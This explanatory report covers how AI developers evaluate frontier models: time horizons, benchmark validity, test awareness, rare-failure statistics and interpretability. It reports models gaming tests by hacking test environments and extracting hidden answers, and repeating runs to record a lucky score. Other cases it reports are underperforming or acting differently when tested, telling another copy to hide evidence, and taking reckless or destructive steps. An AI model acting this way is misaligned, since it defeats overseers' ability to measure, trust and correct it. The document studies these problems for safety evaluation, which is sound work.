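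p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half. Some testers report the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter than h and is a quarter of h when β is 1.

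GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks it exploited the test environment to learn about a hidden set of checks, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
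| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may only have taken a shorter route. Counting it as success credits the model with long stretches of programming that it didn't do. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, and the long tasks determine where the curve falls to one half. The cheating is also evidence that the model can break into a test environment, a skill METR had not set out to measure.

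METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This reasoning is reasonable, but it's a weak guard against an unexpected capability. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

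METR did get a usable result for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under six hours, so METR could compare the whole range with the dangers it had in mind.

Token limits also affect the measured time horizon. On its hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across a year's models is also about 60% steeper with the larger limit. Forecasts that extrapolate a trend in time horizons to the next model therefore depend on the token limit used in the tests.

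### Tests that models outgrow, and tests of the wrong thing

The longest task in that hacking collection takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is longer than any task the AI Security Institute had tried. The institute reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, even with the tight limit. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the institute as saying that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

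Anthropic's tests of AI research skill have the same problem. They were meant to show when a model was not a danger, because a model that failed them surely could not speed up AI research much. Recent models beat the human scores on nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer rule out that danger. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned to softer evidence. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the staff, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

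Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the timeline. Few of those benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely on the index. The main reason Anthropic gave for its verdict was that its staff had used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company says it is less confident in this verdict than in its verdict on any earlier model.

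A test that is hard enough can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a questionnaire has *construct validity* if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, so that the model remembers the answer instead of working it out. Some answer keys contain errors. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score a lot, which should not happen if the test measures arithmetic.

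Leaks do not always change a benchmark score much. Anthropic's improved checks on a web-search benchmark found 11 problems that Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those problems without the leaks, the model still solved eight, and its overall score dropped only from 86.81% to 86.57%. But the company's original checks had missed all 11, and a developer can correct a score only for the leaks it finds.

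Unpublished tasks offer better protection. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished biological design problem that 57 specialists had already attempted. The model's average performance put it in the top quarter of the specialists, but below the best.

Kearns proposes combining scores from many imperfect benchmarks to infer the ability behind them, as psychologists do with survey answers. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a naive version of this method mostly measures model size. His version accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on benchmarks he had left out more accurately than an earlier method did. It should give better estimates of abilities that several benchmarks each partly measure.

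### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

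These figures depend on the method. Questions that earlier researchers had chosen for one model understated other models' ability by up to 0.08, measured as the gain from better prompts alone. The real transcripts also came from several AI models, and differences in which model wrote them explained 11% of the variation in the ratings.

A model's capability to recognise a test is much easier to measure than its propensity to act on that recognition. Some models write in their chain of thought (the working text before an answer) that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its tests but treats it as a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

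Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned the test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which researchers changed a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

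The error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it predicts that someone will check, or badly because it identifies the scenario as simulated. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform. OpenAI's rule is to find an elicitation method that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's score without underperformance. Fine-tuning on correct answers is one such method. Propensity tests have no equivalent, because no set of correct answers shows what a model would do when it predicts that nobody will check.

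### Looking for abilities nobody has listed

Every test so far begins with a harm that someone has already written down. To find anything else, developers have to let people explore.

One way to look for unexpected capabilities is to let specialists choose their own tests. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview, asking outside partners to test its research ability however they chose. One group gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same work. They ran short of time, so this result too is a lower bound.

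Experts who probe a model can misjudge its abilities in subjects they don't know well. Several of the biology specialists agreed that Mythos Preview helps most where the user knows least, but one warned that this might be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. The same weakness could lead an expert to overlook a real ability in a neighbouring subject.

Trial use by the developer's own staff covers a wider range of tasks than designed tests, because staff bring the model real problems. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one as a new best. Staff reports can also be misleading. In the first weeks, several people at Anthropic believed the model had made a major research contribution on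 its own, but when the company followed up, each contribution turned out to be smaller than claimed.

Monitoring helps to find behaviour that users don't notice. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use with uncovering incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this mildly reassuring, since a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour would probably catch worse. It would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid the monitors. A tester who sees the model only before release can't tell whether it actually misbehaves less.

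Reports from the public come last but cover the widest range of inputs, because customers try things that no tester would think of, as AI Dungeon players did with GPT-3. But by the time a customer reports a dangerous ability, other customers can already use it. Trial use has a milder version of the same problem, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

### Test again, or act

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff reads the results. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. Deeper research is slow and expensive, and staff may be using the model in the meantime.

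More testing is worth the delay if some possible result would change what the developer does. For known biological weapons, another trial would have changed little, since Anthropic already had suitable safeguards and meant to use them whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The case for another test is stronger when the alternative is a drastic step such as halting development, and when the test can show whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI reduces the delay by starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

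Repeating the same test is often pointless. If METR had run GPT-5.6 Sol through the same tasks again, it would probably have got the same three answers, because the problem was with the tasks. METR needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on. Until somebody builds them, developers will have to make decisions without a reliable measurement.

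## What a clean test record says about rare failures

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. This is good evidence that the model usually refuses, but a company that will handle millions of requests also has to worry about a failure that happens once in 100,000 times. A capability test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, but here the developer wants an upper bound on how often the model fails, which a short calculation provides.

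### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

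The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *R-BED* (2026) calculates from this formula that it takes 29 clean trials to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

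The 3,000 refusals are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It applies equally to the test and to later use:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials reveal it | Average failures in 10 million uses | Chance of at least one failure in 10 million uses |
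|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in ten million | 0.03% | 1 | 63% |

A model that fails once in a million trials will almost certainly pass the test and almost certainly fail in use.

A clean record of *n* trials gives little assurance that even the next *n* will be clean. If the developer started with no idea of the failure rate and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of another *n* clean trials is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is barely above one half when *n* is large. A developer with good reason to expect very few failures can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from that reason and not from the tests.

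Software engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing could not demonstrate the extremely low failure rates people wanted from safety-critical software. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. For conventional safety functions, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists evidence other than test results alongside the statistical bounds. Engineers can get some of that evidence from a program's modular design, which a trained network lacks.

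### What counts as a trial

Public test sets for harmful requests usually contain far fewer than 3,000 items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, it has a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, and a 12% chance on the largest set. Seven of the eight sets are big enough to detect a rate of one in 100.

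The number of attempts can also overstate the evidence. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 requests, each repeated 100 times. If some requests nearly always work and others nearly never do, the developer has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model had up to 30 chances to solve. Neither count can be used as *n* in the formula, and a "0%" reported without the number of trials doesn't support any bound.

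The assumption of independence is even harder to defend when a model works through a long job with memory and tools, because early steps change later ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes such work from its reliability model for this reason. The count of clean tests also has to restart after each round of retraining.

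### Forecasting the worst queries from a small sample

Recording only passes and failures throws information away. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a request that it refused today may have had a one-in-ten chance of getting a harmful answer, or one in ten billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured that chance for each query and used it to predict the worst query in a much larger set. Their method has five steps:

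1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, measure the probability *p* of the harmful output. The tester can sample many answers, or calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful text.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
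5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample increase with its size. If *p* is the worst query's chance of success, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Falling by a third each time, it reaches about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 60.

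Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after their later training. A helper model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

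They also used a small sample of instructions to forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the model prefer the bad answer.

An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks the method's main assumption, because the later queries no longer come from the same source as the first ones. Jones and colleagues did not test this case. They also used no more than 500,000 queries, although they note that deployed models handle billions a day.

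### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Random sampling spends nearly every trial on cases where nothing goes wrong. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws from a different distribution in which failures are common, and gives each failure less weight to compensate:

P(failure) = average of [ p(x)/q(x) ] over all samples, counting samples without a failure as zero

p(x) is the probability of case x under the original distribution, and q(x) is its probability under the new one. Suppose the new distribution makes every failing case 100,000 times more likely, and 10% of the samples now fail. Each failure has weight p(x)/q(x) = 1/100,000, so the estimated failure rate under the original distribution is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million.

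Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on very small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens generated by eight recipes, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and a "failure" occurred when the model's top prediction was one chosen token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to produce such events reliably by random sampling.

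The two importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output, to find strings that made the model more likely to output the chosen token. Two other methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, didn't need to find a failing input. The better one split the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but it has to find some failing inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to work out. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen value, but the probability of that value is easy to estimate by treating the outputs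 as random.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied more realistic failures by estimating how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question. They first asked five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) the 313 StrongREJECT questions and sampled 10,000 answers to each question from each model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions over 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

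To avoid taking 10,000 samples, the researchers built an unsafe version of each model. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe one. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

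The check cannot cover rates much lower than that, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure them. Angell and colleagues also excluded questions for which the brute-force sample contained no harmful answers, so the comparison does not test the method on the rarest failures. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and the second model makes mistakes.

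The chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on how a question was worded. The researchers had another model rewrite each question in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and about 1 in 700 with the worst rewrite. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings.

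Importance sampling can be precise when failures are less rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to benchmarks where models almost always answer correctly and reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

A one-in-a-million event can result from six one-in-ten events in a row. In *splitting* methods, the tester scores how close each case comes to failure, keeps the closest tenth, makes altered copies of those, and repeats the process. Multiplying the shares from all the stages gives the probability of the event.

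Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to measure how often models write far too much. It needs only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models. In one experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 prompts, and the top tenth produced at least 878 tokens. The next stages raised the bar to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last set of prompts, about a third of the responses reached the target of 20,000, which gives

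0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003

or roughly one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. Plain random sampling would have produced only one or two such responses in that many. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, and among ten open-weight models the rates ran from about one in 800 to every prompt tried.

The averages agreed with random sampling in four cases where the researchers used both, but they do not claim that the averages are accurate for much rarer events. They generated 40-token prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filter blocked 73% of them. When they used a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore advise using the figures to compare models under the same prompts, not to forecast how often the problem will occur in use.

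In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated much lower probabilities, using Wu and Hilton's small models and the same range of one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They applied splitting to the model's internal state instead of its input. At each stage, they kept the states in which the chosen token came closest to being the top prediction, then made slightly altered copies of them.

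In their comparison, the methods erred in different directions. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had ranked it first, but only after adjusting every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known answers, which a developer would not have. The recombination method tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates were more scattered and some were far too low, because it relied on an approximate description of which internal states normally occur.

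The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting scored best or tied. When underestimates were penalised much more, the recombination method scored best because most of its errors were overestimates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough would probably prefer overestimates, and would certainly not want a method that returns zero when its search fails.

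### Bounds that are certain, but in the wrong direction

All the figures so far are estimates or hold only with some level of confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) offers bounds that are mathematically certain. The method treats every possible answer to one fixed prompt as a path through a tree that branches at each token. The model assigns a probability to each branch, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that answer.

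The program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, however badly the program chooses its branches. In tests on two Llama models and Phi-4, it found harmful answers that random sampling missed. In one case, it found an unlikely token that always led the model to a harmful answer.

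However, this is a lower bound, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound was about 6 in 10 million, while the upper bound from random sampling with the same computing budget was 4.9%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. Across the experiments, the upper bounds from sampling ranged from about 4% to 28%. To get a guaranteed upper bound from the tree, the program would have to follow harmless branches until they accounted for nearly all of the probability, which is infeasible for all but short answers.

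### What the tester has to know beforehand

Each of these methods starts from a definition of failure and a source of cases:

| Work | What counted as a failure | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A particular harmful text, keyword or answer choice | Queries and instructions written by a helper model |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | One chosen token as the top prediction | Eight recipes for random strings |
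| Angell and colleagues | An answer that a judge model marks as harmful, made up or flattering | Fixed questions and their rewrites |
| Eshra and colleagues | A response that is too long or too repetitive | Token strings from another model's vocabulary |
| Nazeri and colleagues | In most of the tests, a word from a short list | One prompt at a time |

None of them gives a bound for a failure that nobody has described. A tester who measures how often a model explains a known poison learns nothing about a skill that isn't being tested. The tester also has to specify an event before steering a model towards it or scoring how close the model came.

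A broad definition of failure helps to some extent. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a failure as anything for which a second model, acting as a judge, answers "yes" to a question, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. A judge that looks for "anything seriously harmful" could catch kinds of harm that the developer never listed, but only those it can detect. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge does not detect.

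The source of the test cases matters just as much, because a model's failure rate depends on how people use it. If one prompt in a million defeats the safeguards, an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly, so failures can be more common in use than in testing. The failure rate in use can also differ from the test rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if the test prompts look exactly like real ones.

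Wu and Hilton propose dealing with a change in use by choosing a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that might come up, including the cues that a deceptive model would wait for. If no input is more than *K* times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *K* times the rate in the test. But a very wide distribution makes *K* very large. If *K* is a million, guaranteeing a rate below one in ten million in use requires a rate below one in ten trillion in the test, which would take 30 trillion clean trials to show by random sampling. This is one reason to want methods that work at extremely low probabilities. Researchers have so far checked such methods only down to about one in a billion, on models with four layers or fewer.

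Real conversations are a better source for testing ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes responses in conversations that people had with a deployed model. The researchers search the results for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had named, measure how common each one is, and check the figures against real use after release. This is the closest thing to a test for failures nobody has described, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. By the rule of three, if auditors read 100,000 independent conversations and found nothing wrong, they could put the rate of any failure they would have recognised below 3 in 100,000, provided that people use the new model as they used the old one. A new ability would give people a reason to use the model differently.

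## What examining a model's internals can and cannot show

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. A developer can also record every number a model computes while it reads a prompt and writes a reply. *Interpretability* research tries to explain the model's behaviour from these numbers. If it worked well enough, researchers might find a dangerous ability without first guessing which prompt would reveal it.

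A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer reads and adds to. The model turns the final version of the list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept such as "Paris" or "harmful request" often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

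### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for one concept in the activations. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, some with the concept and some without, and record the activations *h* at one layer. They then search for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make this probability high for the first group and low for the second:

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

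After that, the probe takes in the activations from any new prompt and gives out a single number.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using 4,046 examples. They tested it on 3,850 examples from other sources. Some contained *jailbreaks* (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training examples. The AUROC was about 0.999, which means the probe almost always scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one.

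A probe can get a high score for the wrong reason. In an early version of an experiment by Smith and colleagues, only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have sorted the examples by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed the difference and removed it. Even a probe that has found the right concept shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

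To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes one method, activation patching. Researchers run the model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and save one component's activations. They then run it on a sentence about the Colosseum and replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component helps cause it.

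Each probe detects one concept, which someone has to name and illustrate with examples. The 0.999 figure measures how well the probe sorts prompts, not how much of the model's behaviour depends on the concept. Probes take little compute, so a developer can use them to watch for a danger it already knows about. But because they need labelled examples, they miss dangers that nobody has listed, as capability tests do.

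### Features and circuits

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so researchers hoped they would reveal things nobody was looking for. They address superposition, in which a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. As a result, most single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller-scale network that takes in the model's activations *x*, converts them into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and tries to rebuild *x* from that list. In a common version, training minimises

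‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt copy. The first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises using many entries of *f* at once, so for any given token nearly all of them are zero. The entries are called *features*. Researchers, or another AI model, look at the passages where a feature is active and give it a name.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, the 30 million were at most about 3% of the total.

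Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. An *attribution graph* is a diagram for one prompt in which arrows between features show how much each contributed to the next. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". A researcher can test this by suppressing "Texas" and checking whether the model still answers "Austin". According to *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead for a rhyme.

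No good figure exists for how much of a model's behaviour such graphs explain. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. One commenter in an online discussion that year estimated that each published explanation accounted for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

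### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues had built their probe as a baseline for judging sparse autoencoders. It stayed near-perfect on new kinds of prompt, while a probe using five or more autoencoder features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds but worse on new ones. They had expected a probe limited to a few features to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would pick up the concept of harmful intent and ignore accidental patterns. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

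Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent advantage over simple methods either, although two of them had worked on the DeepMind project. Their *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern of promising results disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The same check isn't possible on a real language model because nobody knows its true features.

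Sam Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's experiments, objected that the DeepMind experiment was a poor test of autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into concepts might not produce a much better probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether a classifier handles new cases better if it depends on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues also had doubts. They had assumed that "harmful intent" was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, and in hindsight they were unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have done better. But they had also tried other tasks and read other groups' negative results, and they thought that if autoencoders were a large advance, finding a good use for them should not have taken so long. They made research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

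They did find autoencoders useful for discovery. An autoencoder feature had drawn their attention to the question marks, although Kantamneni and colleagues later found such patterns with simpler methods. Discovery is the most important use for handling unexpected capabilities, but researchers disagree about how much to expect from it. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

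### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different way to read activations without labels, called the *Jacobian lens*. It takes the activations at one layer and returns a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activations at that layer would change the final layer's activations, for the same token and all later ones. They averaged the result over many positions in a thousand prompts:

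J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying the current activations by J roughly predicts the final layer's activations, which the model's last step converts into a score for every word. Because J is an average, it captures what the activations tend to make the model say in general, not only what the model says in one context.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

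The researchers checked the lens by swapping concepts. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also divided the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens can read (the "J-space") and the rest, and tried swapping each separately:

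| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own direction for the word | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation, but it accounted for nearly all of the effect on what the model reported. However, the lens leaves a lot out, because the J-space makes up at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. The lens also reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

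### Searching for a planted problem

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether interpretability tools would help in a real investigation. One team deliberately trained a model to have a hidden flaw, and several other teams tried to find it. Amodei gives a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task as an example of such a flaw. He reports that several of the teams succeeded, and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

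The test is weaker evidence for interpretability than it sounds. Marks, whose team ran it, later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well. Investigators who can search the data may not need to look inside the model. The teams also knew that there was something to find, which a developer examining a new model doesn't know.

The tests may also overstate how well the simpler methods work. In a reply to a critic of interpretability, another commenter noted that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a model with a planted flaw. A commercial model's flaws might therefore be harder to detect from its outputs, and its internals might be a better guide.

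Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that favoured answers its training had mistakenly rewarded, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code. These words would give an investigator a good lead, but the researchers already knew both flaws.

Interpretability has so far played a supporting role in audits of real models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes its interpretability work on recent models as "limited" and treats it as some extra reassurance alongside tests, trial use and monitoring. In a June 2026 audit that went a little further, Anthropic reported that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to finish a user's task, and that the model's internals represented those steps as transgressions while it took them. This finding helps to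 distinguish a breach of the rules from a mistake, but people had already seen the behaviour without examining the model's internals.

### Reading the chain of thought

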